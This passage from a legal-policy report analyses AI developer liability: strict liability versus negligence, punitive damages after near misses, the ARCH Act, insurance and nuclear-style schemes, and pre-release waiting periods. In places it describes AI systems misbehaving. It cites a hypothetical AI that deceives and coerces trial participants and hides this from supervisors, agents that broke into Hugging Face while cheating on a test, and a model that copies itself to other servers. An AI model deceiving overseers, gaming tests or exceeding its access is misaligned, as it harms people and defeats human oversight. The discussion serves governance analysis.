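- how great the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
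- whether it suits the place where it happens;
- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

Under the Third Restatement of Torts (2010), an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened a farmer's mink, which killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability to the farmer's loss because the rule exists to deal with damage from flying rock and violent shocks.

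Courts also tend to reject strict liability when ordinary care would have prevented the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), thousands of gallons of a toxic, flammable chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer that had shipped it strictly liable, reasoning that carelessness had probably caused the leak, so negligence law could deal with it.

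### Weil's argument for liability without fault

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing a frontier model to blasting or keeping a pet tiger. His argument has four steps.

1. Training and releasing a frontier model creates a risk of very large harm to other people, and reasonable care does not remove it.
2. Courts cannot reliably judge how much safety research was reasonable, or whether a developer should have held a model back.
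3. A developer that pays only when a court finds fault will therefore leave part of the risk to others.
4. So it should pay for the harm its models cause, whether or not it was at fault.

Weil supports the claim about courts with the example of a driver who runs someone over with an SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, Weil expects a developer that ran all the standard tests to escape liability if someone then tricks its model into running a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

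Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability would also be simpler to apply, because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. It would give developers a reason to look for new precautions as well as adopt the known ones.

Suppose a research project costs $20 million and has a one in four chance of producing a technique that cuts expected harm by $200 million. Its expected benefit is $50 million, which exceeds its cost, so it should go ahead. But if no other company does such research, a court is unlikely to find a developer negligent for skipping it, so a developer subject only to negligence law saves $20 million by not doing it. A developer that expects to pay for all harm has reason to do the research, because spending $20 million reduces its expected liability by $50 million.

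### Whether care can remove the risk

Weil supports his first premise mainly by pointing out that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, whereas engineers do know how to run a nuclear power plant safely. The attack on Hugging Face (case C) gives him some support, because OpenAI tried to isolate its agents and failed. But if better isolation and a quicker response to the early warnings would have stopped the attack, a judge who followed Posner would apply negligence rather than strict liability.

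Judges who imposed strict liability for blasting had seen the damage dynamite does, but the catastrophes Weil has in mind are still forecasts. A judge who is unsure whether the risk is "highly significant" could reasonably leave the question to a legislature.

Another obstacle to strict liability is that, under the Third Restatement, no activity in common usage can count as abnormally dangerous, as Ketan Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who also co-wrote the 2024 paper by van der Merwe and colleagues, expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would make the "abnormally dangerous" label harder to defend.

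A supporter of strict liability can answer that training frontier models is not a common activity, even though chatbot use is, because only a handful of companies train them. That answer is plausible, but the Third Restatement's commentary weakens it by treating electric wires and gas mains as commonly used because they reach most homes, even though a single company may run them. Since so many people use chatbots every week, a court could reach the same conclusion about frontier models. A legislature can avoid this dispute by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous by statute.

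### Harm that other people do with a model

Existing doctrine fits poorly when a criminal misuses a model, as in case B. The Third Restatement's test is whether an activity is dangerous even when *everyone* takes care, which a murderer does not do. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them. Ramakrishnan cites a 1985 Oregon case about a gun maker, in which the court required the danger to come from the activity itself rather than from improper use.

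He also thinks the refusal is right. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to empty somebody's cryptocurrency wallet, or make sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to far more computers. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases, merely for releasing a useful tool.

One reply is to limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, which would exclude abilities like sending email. Ramakrishnan objects that the line is hard to draw. If attacking a power grid without human help is an abnormally dangerous capability, a court must still decide whether finding weaknesses in sophisticated code is one too, and then whether finding them in simple code is. These abilities differ in how much risk each creates and how good the reasons are for releasing a model that has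 it, which a negligence court would weigh anyway.

A legislature could instead apply strict liability only when the harm is catastrophic, whatever capability caused it. Courts would then not have to classify capabilities. But the rule could still cover ordinary tools, because malware sent through an efficient email program could also do a billion dollars of damage if it spread far enough.

Weil's argument is therefore strongest when a model does something neither its developer nor its user wanted. It is weaker for misuse, although developers can still reduce misuse through filters and monitoring, and strict liability would give them a reason to improve both.

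### Whether negligence law would be enough

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can apply to the decision to release a model. He quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil argues that when a failure comes from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, a court cannot identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that the developer could have chosen not to release the model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

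He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself against a claim of this kind by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. A developer that admitted releasing a model it could not control might even face punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan would also let juries infer carelessness from any clear malfunction, such as a model encouraging a child to kill himself. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had been careful.

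Legislatures could set specific duties for developers. A statute might require them to cut cyber tests off from the internet, or to stop a run as soon as a monitoring tool raises an alarm. Hugging Face could then show that a developer had broken a rule, instead of asking a jury to decide what a careful laboratory would have done.

Weil replies that specific duties cover only hazards that somebody has already identified. Anthropic conceded in a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047 that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research". A developer could comply with every such duty and still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

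Strict liability and a strengthened negligence rule differ in practice only for developers that did everything a jury would expect of them and still caused serious harm. Nobody knows how large that group would be, because juries have not yet decided such cases. Strict liability would change a great deal if juries would excuse a company that followed industry practice, as Weil expects, but it would change little except the cost of suing if they would nearly always find a developer negligent after a catastrophe.

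Negligence trials can also reveal useful information. The complaint in *Raine*, for instance, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a model a day before a Google release. A plaintiff has less reason to look for such facts if the developer must pay whether or not it was negligent. Ramakrishnan gives this argument only limited weight, because lawyers would still look for evidence of bad conduct, hoping to win larger damages.

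### Benefits that the developer does not collect

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability would make developers bear all the costs of their models while they collect only part of the benefits. In the example above of a model released three months early, a developer that would earn $100 million but pay for $200 million of expected harm would hold the model back, even though users would gain another $150 million from the early release. Under negligence, a court that counted the users' benefits should find the release reasonable, so the developer would go ahead.

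In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects developers to keep releasing models at about the same pace unless their expected liability approaches the benefits, because customers will pay higher prices. That argument applies only to benefits reflected in prices, which the $150 million in this example is not. His argument about other benefits is stronger. He says governments should reward them directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on strangers. A subsidy of a little over $100 million, paid only on release, would solve the problem in this example.

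Ramakrishnan doubts that a subsidy could be targeted precisely enough. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often. A grant will not change that, because the company receives the money regardless of how the model answers. The government would have to pay for particular answers in particular circumstances, which no agency is likely to manage.

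This objection is persuasive for everyday injuries but less so against a rule limited to catastrophes, because one answer about a medicine will not kill a hundred people. But Ramakrishnan argues that catastrophic capabilities can have outside benefits too. A model that can find and exploit software flaws helps attackers, but it also helps defenders repair their systems first. If the defenders gain more, strict liability could delay a release that would make the public safer.

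### Punitive damages after a near miss

Strict liability also has a gap in the worst cases, when nobody could collect damages because the developer would be bankrupt or the courts would no longer function. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil expects most of the harm from AI to come in such cases, so he proposes making developers pay for these risks earlier. When a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for both the victims' losses and the larger risk it took.

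His usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its human supervisors. Some participants fall ill and sue. No one intended the deception, and the developer could not have known that its system would behave this way in a drug trial rather than somewhere far more dangerous.

To make the developer's expected payments equal the risk, the award has to be

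punitive award = expected uncompensable harm ÷ probability of the compensable accident

If releasing a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the expected uncompensable harm is $100 million. If the release also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a related accident with $10 million in losses, the punitive award after that accident is $100 million divided by 1/100, or $10 billion, which is 1,000 times the victims' loss. Before release, the developer faces a 1 in 100 chance of paying $10 billion, so its expected payment is $100 million, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

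Without the division, the award would be $100 million, and a 1 per cent chance of paying it would cost the developer $1 million on average. Weil's presentations differ on whether to make this adjustment. In his 2024 essay, 100 participants lose $100,000 each in a trial of a system that also creates a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. He awards them $2 billion in total, which is the expected harm from the catastrophe, without adjusting for the probability of the trial accident.

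A fuller formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, N is the expected uncompensable harm, and C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss. C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. In the $10 million accident, C<sub>T</sub> is 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, so the formula multiplies N by 100 and gives $10 billion again. But Weil also describes C<sub>T</sub> as the harm the system actually did. Under that definition, C<sub>T</sub> is $10 million and the award falls to $100 million, so a statute would have to specify which definition applies.

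The last two terms are elasticities, which measure how much precautions reduce the risk of catastrophe relative to how much they reduce the risk of compensable injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2. E<sub>A</sub> is the average for all the compensable injuries. The adjustment gives larger awards for accidents whose prevention most reduces the risk of catastrophe. The example has only one kind of accident, so the ratio of the two elasticities is 1.

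Weil included this adjustment because developers could otherwise focus on preventing the small accidents that trigger lawsuits and do little about the large risk behind them. For instance, a developer might train its model never to deceive trial participants without making it more honest elsewhere.

### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

A jury would have to estimate N. Weil suggests listing the ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe, then testing whether the model is capable of each one and how likely it would be to act on that capability. Experts would add up the expected harm across the list. He regards the total as a minimum, since the list would miss some dangers.

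The estimates could differ enormously. If the plaintiff's expert put the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the award would rise from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Weil answers that any policy for reducing AI risk rests on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how a model failed. His own rules limit that advantage, because the jury may use the accident to decide which dangers to examine but must judge their probability from what the developer knew or should have known beforehand. Mistakes also matter more in court, because a jury that overestimates a risk could bankrupt a company, while a regulator that does so may require unnecessary tests.

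The proposal also depends on small accidents being much more common than catastrophes. The $10 million accident is 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe, so an award of $10 billion can cover $10 trillion of harm. If it were only ten times as likely, the award would have to be $1 trillion. Weil accepts that punitive damages would then fail to deter the most extreme risks. The proposal would be weakest against the danger that most worries him, a model that behaves well until it can do great damage, because such a model would produce few early accidents.

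The attack on Hugging Face shows how such a case might go. Hugging Face's losses were small enough for OpenAI to pay, and OpenAI's agents did something nobody had told them to do. Hugging Face's lawyers would argue that agents able to break into one company could have broken into a hospital network or a power grid. OpenAI would reply that these agents were trying to cheat on a test and had no reason to attack a power grid. The jury would have to decide how much the attack on Hugging Face reveals about the risk of a more harmful one.

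### The Supreme Court's limits

Weil's proposal conflicts with existing law, under which courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, or something close to it. A victim of an AI accident could seldom prove such conduct. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that judges could not easily drop this requirement for AI alone, and that legislation is the more likely route.

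A legislature could not remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 because his new car had been repainted. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The Court said that few awards of ten times the loss or more will be constitutional, but it allowed for higher ratios when an especially bad act causes only a small loss. An award of 1,000 times the loss is far outside the normal range.

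Weil replies that some precedents do support high multiples, and that his awards would deter conduct that compensation alone deters too little, which is an accepted purpose of punitive damages. The most helpful precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld a $10 million award on a loss of $19,000. Several justices considered the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. A statute that set out Weil's formula in advance would also address one of the concerns in *Gore*, that companies should have fair notice of the penalties they face.

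*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. It also explained that the potential harm considered in earlier cases was potential harm to the plaintiff. Almost none of the victims of a $10 trillion catastrophe would be part of the lawsuit over the $10 million accident. Weil could argue that his award charges the developer for a risk rather than punishing it for an injury, but the Court has not yet drawn that distinction. Unless it does, an award as large as his formula requires would probably not survive an appeal.

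### The ARCH Act

Strict liability faces no similar constitutional limit on the size of compensation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. It declares developing, training and releasing a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, which would settle the argument about common usage.

Under the bill, a company is a frontier AI developer if it has carried out a training run above 10^26 operations and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thinking and to cause catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary, describes the threshold as a feature of the model, but the bill applies it to the developer. A large company could therefore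 be liable for a smaller model, while a newcomer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would not be.

Deployers, distributors, cloud companies, toolmakers, universities and users are exempt unless a frontier developer controls them, but they remain liable under other laws. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to legal scholar Kevin Frazier's concern that state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The exemption partly addresses that concern.

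**What harm triggers it.** Strict liability would begin at any of these points:

- 100 deaths;
- 500 people with substantial injuries or illness;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months.

Deaths and injuries count toward the threshold whether they come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight deaths, would fall below the threshold. The attack on Hugging Face most likely would too, unless a court regarded the company's servers as critical infrastructure. A hundred separate suicides linked to one company's chatbots in a year could reach it, but a bereaved family would have to prove that the company's models had caused at least 99 other deaths. If families could do that, the rule would also apply to the everyday conversations that Ramakrishnan fears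 developers would restrict.

As under the institute's product liability bill, any frontier developer in the "chain of development" could have to pay all the damages. The chain includes the company that trained the original model and any other frontier developer that substantially modified it. A company that publishes a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm in the five years after publication. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers or to send victims to private arbitration.

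**Which defences remain.** A developer could not defend itself by showing that it took care, or that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It could still argue that the harm was below the threshold, that its model did not cause it, that its own contribution was too remote, or that the victim sued more than six years after discovering the injury. It could also raise federal defences such as the First Amendment.

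The bill does not mention crimes by users. The summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example of catastrophic harm, so the drafters evidently meant to cover misuse. But a developer could argue that the terrorist, not the model, caused the deaths. A sentence ruling out that defence would avoid years of litigation. The exemptions and the open-weight clause are also loosely drafted, because they refer to a "high-capability AI model" and the bill never defines that term.

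Victims could sue individually or as a class. The state's attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when the harm is to critical infrastructure. The law would apply if the harm happened in the state, if it happened to a resident of the state, or if the model was merely available there. Because of that last condition, one state could set the rule for accidents anywhere in the world, and developers would surely challenge that in court.

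Two state bills that Ramakrishnan lists are much narrower. A Michigan bill would let minors harmed by companion chatbots sue and seek punitive damages. A 2026 Florida bill would let minors and their guardians claim up to $10,000 per violation from companion chatbot operators.

Weil's second proposal would make developers pay heavily after small accidents, because no court could collect the damages for a large enough catastrophe. The ARCH Act instead leaves small accidents to existing law and imposes strict liability only once the harm is catastrophic. It would have its full effect when the harm is above that threshold but the developer can still pay for it. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models, but the ARCH Act has no insurance requirement.

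## Whether developers and insurers could pay

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount the developer could lose. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award, whether it is a person with no money or a large company facing an enormous claim. Insurance would make more money available to victims, and under some conditions it would also make developers more careful. The United States has combined liability with insurance for nuclear power since 1957, and several writers want to do something similar for AI.

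### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He can lose no more than $30,000, so a bill for $100,000 deters him no more than a bill for $30,000 would. He will probably take too little care, and he may take up a dangerous activity that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm it caused.

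Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution would cut that chance to 0.05 per cent. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $500 million (0.05 per cent of $1 trillion). But a strictly liable developer that can lose at most $50 billion would save only $25 million in expected liability (0.05 per cent of $50 billion). It would therefore refuse to spend $30 million on the precaution, even though the benefit to society is more than 16 times the cost.

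The same problem distorts the decision to release the model. Without the precaution, the expected harm is $1 billion but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million, so it would release the model to earn a profit of $100 million.

Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence, because a company that takes proper care is not liable. In the example, a developer that skips the precaution expects to pay $50 million, and one that takes it expects to pay nothing. A developer would therefore spend up to $50 million on the precaution, twice as much as under strict liability but only a tenth of what the precaution is worth.

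A later paper, also called *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reaches the opposite ranking when precautions cost money rather than effort. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, which makes precautions cheaper for it. This matters less the rarer the accident, so it would do little to change the ranking for a catastrophe with a 0.1 per cent chance.

### How insurance changes the incentive

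A company that could not pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one. If the owner in Shavell's example, who has $30,000, bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would go toward harm he would never have had to pay for. This is a reason to require insurance. An insurer that must cover the whole loss will charge for the whole risk, so the company pays for that risk in advance.

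An insurer can also influence how a company behaves. It can charge safer customers less, inspect their premises, or refuse cover until they adopt a precaution. Some cyber insurers, for instance, require customers to log in with more than a password. But insurance also weakens a company's reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Which effect is stronger depends on whether the insurer can observe the company's precautions. In Shavell's model, a company with compulsory full cover takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe them and adjust the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot observe them, the company takes no care, because precautions no longer save it any money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again found that insurance requirements tend to improve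 incentives only when insurers can observe care.

An insurer could check fairly easily that a developer's test machines have no route to the internet, but would find it much harder to judge whether staff take warnings seriously. The latter mattered in case C, where OpenAI could have responded earlier to warning signs.

### When insurers prevent harm and when they do not

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance can reduce harm compared with liability alone only where something already makes companies too careless, and only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the conclusion, although he states that the company did not fund the research.

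He expects the benefit to be greatest for catastrophes that harm outsiders. Customers can stop using a product that harms them, but outsiders can't put that pressure on its maker, and executives easily neglect a disaster that has never happened. One of his examples, which he wrote before the Hugging Face attack, is a model that copies itself to other servers during a test and commits major cybercrimes.

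Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are no past claims for an AI catastrophe. Trout finds that insurers have sometimes estimated risks well without past claims. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's estimate was once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

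Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have recognised, even if they cannot measure it well, but do badly with dangers they never considered. An AI agent escaping from a test is now a recognised danger, but insurers may not yet have thought of the accident that will cost them most.

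Insurers also have difficulty covering losses that happen together. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, so an insurer can pay for a few of them from everyone's premiums. But if thousands of businesses rely on one model, a single flaw could harm them all on the same day.

Insurers can also save money by avoiding claims without preventing harm. Trout cites research on cyber insurers whose lawyers hide damaging information, and on employment insurers that mainly coach employers to avoid being sued. He thinks strict liability would help, because hiding evidence of carelessness is less useful to a company that must pay whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer for the whole industry might even resist better safety practices, since courts could then expect all its customers to follow them.

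### The market for AI cover

At the end of 2025, developers relied mostly on ordinary business insurance. One common type of policy covers mistakes in professional work, such as a bug written by a coding agent, and another covers bodily injury and damage to physical property. Few of these policies mentioned AI, but according to Trout, brokers expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of loss seen so far, including false statements by chatbots and copyright violations.

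Insurers had begun to withdraw some of this cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. But *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) reports that major insurers were also piloting policies for financial losses caused by chatbots' false statements. At the start of 2026, a business that used AI therefore had to check whether its general policy still covered AI losses or whether it needed a separate one.

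Developers were mostly uninsured against catastrophes. Trout thinks their policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they also limit the payment for any one claim. Insurers told him that a developer might be able to buy a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. He expects that nobody would sell much more than $500 million of cover, which is half of the ARCH Act's threshold for property damage.

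The largest developers could pay large damages themselves. Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover no more than $20 billion for one company, so he considers whether a bill of that size would bankrupt a developer. He finds this very unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but plausible for smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere.

He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025 but which owned little that it could easily sell. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company was later seeking new money at more than four times that valuation. But a valuation isn't money the company can spend, and after a catastrophe investors might refuse to put in more just when the company needed it to pay victims.

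Trout concludes that the risk that frontier developers could not pay the damages they owe is not the main reason to insure them. He says this surprised him, because his earlier work had treated that risk as the central problem. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. He is more concerned about the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and safety research that companies neglect because rivals would share the benefit.

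That conclusion is reasonable for a $20 billion loss, but a $1 trillion loss would exhaust almost any developer. Commercial insurance would not solve that problem. In the earlier example, adding a $20 billion policy to the developer's own $50 billion would raise the most the developer would spend on the precaution from $25 million to $35 million, even if the insurer passed on the whole saving. That is still far less than the $500 million the precaution is worth. If insurance makes frontier developers much safer, it will be because insurers inspect them and set conditions, not because more money is at stake.

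### How nuclear power handles the problem

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, though it accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. In the early years of nuclear power, American electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which arranged cover for the public and limited what the industry would have to pay.

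The Act directs claims to the reactor's owner, an arrangement called channelling. Owners must accept all liability for damages that courts award to the public and waive most of their legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). A neighbour injured by radiation therefore does not have to find out whether the owner, the builder or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame.

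The money comes in two layers. Each large plant must carry $500 million of private insurance, up from $450 million before 2024. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the covered reactors must contribute up to $158.0 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted 95 such reactors, which gives

95 × $158.0 million + $500 million = about $15.5 billion

The owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, in annual instalments. A 5 per cent surcharge on these contributions can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage above the limit.

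The owner of the reactor that failed contributes the same amount per reactor as every other owner. Its $158.0 million is only about 1 per cent of the pool, so the threat of paying damages does little to make it more careful, although it would also lose a valuable plant. Safety therefore depends more on inspection. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that provides the first layer of cover, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and charges more where they find problems.

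Owners also have reason to watch one another. They run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the institute got two senior executives dismissed by showing their company's board and the federal regulator the warnings that the company had ignored.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Opponents of nuclear power call the cap a subsidy. *Inadequate Accident Insurance*, a statement by the campaign group Clamshell Alliance, argues that the industry still cannot afford the risk of a catastrophic accident on its own. EBSCO, a reference publisher, reports that critics also say the Act favours nuclear power over other sources of energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the cap with helping to encourage private investment, but does not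 call it a subsidy.

Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. Suppose an accident does $100 billion of damage and the owner has $5 billion. Without the Act, victims would receive at most $5 billion plus whatever insurance the owner had chosen to buy. With the Act, they would receive about $16 billion, and the cap would not deprive them of anything they could have collected from the owner. But if the owner had $40 billion, the cap would protect a large part of its wealth at the victims' expense.

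The cap also shifts risk to the public in the first case, because the owner can run a reactor without paying for the $84 billion of damage above the limit. That benefit is worth $84,000 a year per reactor if each reactor has a one-in-a-million annual chance of the accident, and $8.4 million if the chance is one in 10,000.

The cap is a subsidy, as its critics say, but Trout is right that victims may be better off with the whole scheme than with ordinary liability. His defence works best where the cap is well above what the company could pay. A $16 billion cap would not be well above what the largest AI developers could pay, and he suggests a far higher cap of around $200 billion.

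He argues that a cap much above that would make developers do less without making them take more care. But strict liability is partly meant to reduce the amount of dangerous activity. The historical reason for the cap also doesn't apply, because AI companies have invested heavily without one.

### Copying the scheme for AI

In 2024 Trout proposed that frontier developers should be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and should have to insure against that liability. Only developers would be liable, so a deployer or cloud company would owe nothing, even if it had ignored obvious warnings. This would simplify claims and let insurers concentrate their money on a few policies, but it would also remove a deployer's legal reason to prevent a catastrophe.

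The effect of compulsory insurance would depend heavily on the details of the requirement. Trout expects little from a law that makes many AI businesses carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and the largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to challenge its decisions.

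Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would not let them use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. He doubts that insurers would offer that much cover, so he wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. If the premium were 10 per cent of the maximum payout, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million, which the largest developers could afford but many smaller ones could not. Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less cover.

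A mutual would have access to the developers' own engineers, who understand the models better than any outside insurer. But the developers that owned it would be competitors, reluctant to reveal their research or accept a rule that delayed their next release. Trout also acknowledges an objection from Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance and doubt that insurers could tell a safer AI company from a more dangerous one. Premiums might then depend mostly on a company's size and the uses of its models. Such premiums could discourage a developer from expanding too fast, but they would not be lower for one that isolated its tests.

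Developers could also promise to contribute to a joint fund after an accident, as reactor owners do. But there are far fewer developers than reactor owners. Five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise $15 billion, and the accident might damage the finances of all five.

A fund could help the hospital in case D if its rules allowed payment once the hospital showed that an AI system had carried out the attack, without having to identify the developer. But a fund financed by a flat charge gives no developer a reason to be safer than the rest. Trout makes this criticism of the American oil spill fund, which collects a fixed tax on each barrel, and considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

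Some losses are too large for any private scheme, so the government could act as insurer of last resort. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government does this for small reactors, promising up to $500 million towards a liability limit of $560 million. Tran questions whether taxpayers should support AI companies in this way, since AI does not clearly provide a public good as vaccination does. Victims may also live in countries outside the scheme.

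A government could charge developers for the promise. For a 0.1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in harm, the fair premium would be $1 billion. The precaution would reduce the premium to $500 million, so the developer would save $500 million, which is what the precaution is worth to society. Trout favours charging by risk and suggests spending the proceeds on safety. The charge would act as a tax on risk even for a disaster too large for anyone to compensate.

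But officials would have to estimate the probability. An estimate of 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent would cut the premium from $1 billion to $100 million. Weil's punitive damages for near misses depend on the same kind of estimate. If the government charged nothing and developers expected a rescue anyway, they would have even less reason to be careful.

Shavell also considers requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they take up a dangerous activity. He objects that this excludes small companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. His other remedies include criminal penalties and direct safety rules. Safety rules that companies must meet before starting an activity apply equally to rich and poor companies, but how well they work depends on the regulator who designs them. A company that complies can also go ahead without paying for the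 risk that remains.

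## Kinds of waiting period and what has been proposed

Most proposals for safety rules before a frontier model's release include a time period, often 30 days. Depending on the proposal, this is the minimum time a developer must wait or the maximum time an official may take. When the period ends, the developer may be free to release the model or may still need permission.

### Four ways to delay a release

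The proposals use four basic arrangements, often in combination:

- A minimum wait forbids release until a set number of days after some event, such as notice to a regulator.
- A review window gives a reviewer a set number of days to examine the model, after which release may go ahead.
- An approval regime forbids release until an authority says yes, however long that takes.
- A staged release gives the model to a few chosen users first and to everyone else later.

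Suppose a developer submits its finished model to a regulator on 1 March under a rule with a 30-day period. With a minimum wait, it may release the model on 31 March, even if every test ended on 10 March. With a review window, it may release the model as soon as the regulator finishes its review, or on 31 March if the review is still unfinished. Under an approval regime, it may not release the model until the regulator approves it, even if that takes until April or much later. In a staged release, hospitals and banks might get access on 1 March and the public on 31 March.

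A minimum wait requires only a record of when it began, not a skilled regulator, but the developer may do nothing useful while it waits. A review window limits how long a slow regulator can delay a product, but a model the regulator had no time to examine is still released. An approval regime keeps that model off the market, so the developer and its customers lose out when the regulator is slow. Staged release lets the chosen users fix weaknesses in their software before criminals can get the same model, provided those users keep the model secure.

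### What the rule has to settle

If the waiting period starts when a developer gives notice, the developer could do so while still training the model, and most of the period would pass before there was anything to test. Starting the period when the reviewer receives the finished model avoids this, but developers keep changing their models after release. If every change restarted the period, a developer would have to wait 30 days to fix a dangerous flaw, but if no change did, it could take a weak version through review and improve it afterwards. Several bills deal with this by covering only "substantial" modifications, so someone has to decide which changes are substantial.

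The rule must also specify who can stop a release. An official can act within hours but may be mistaken or under political pressure, while a judge gives the developer more protection but needs evidence and time.

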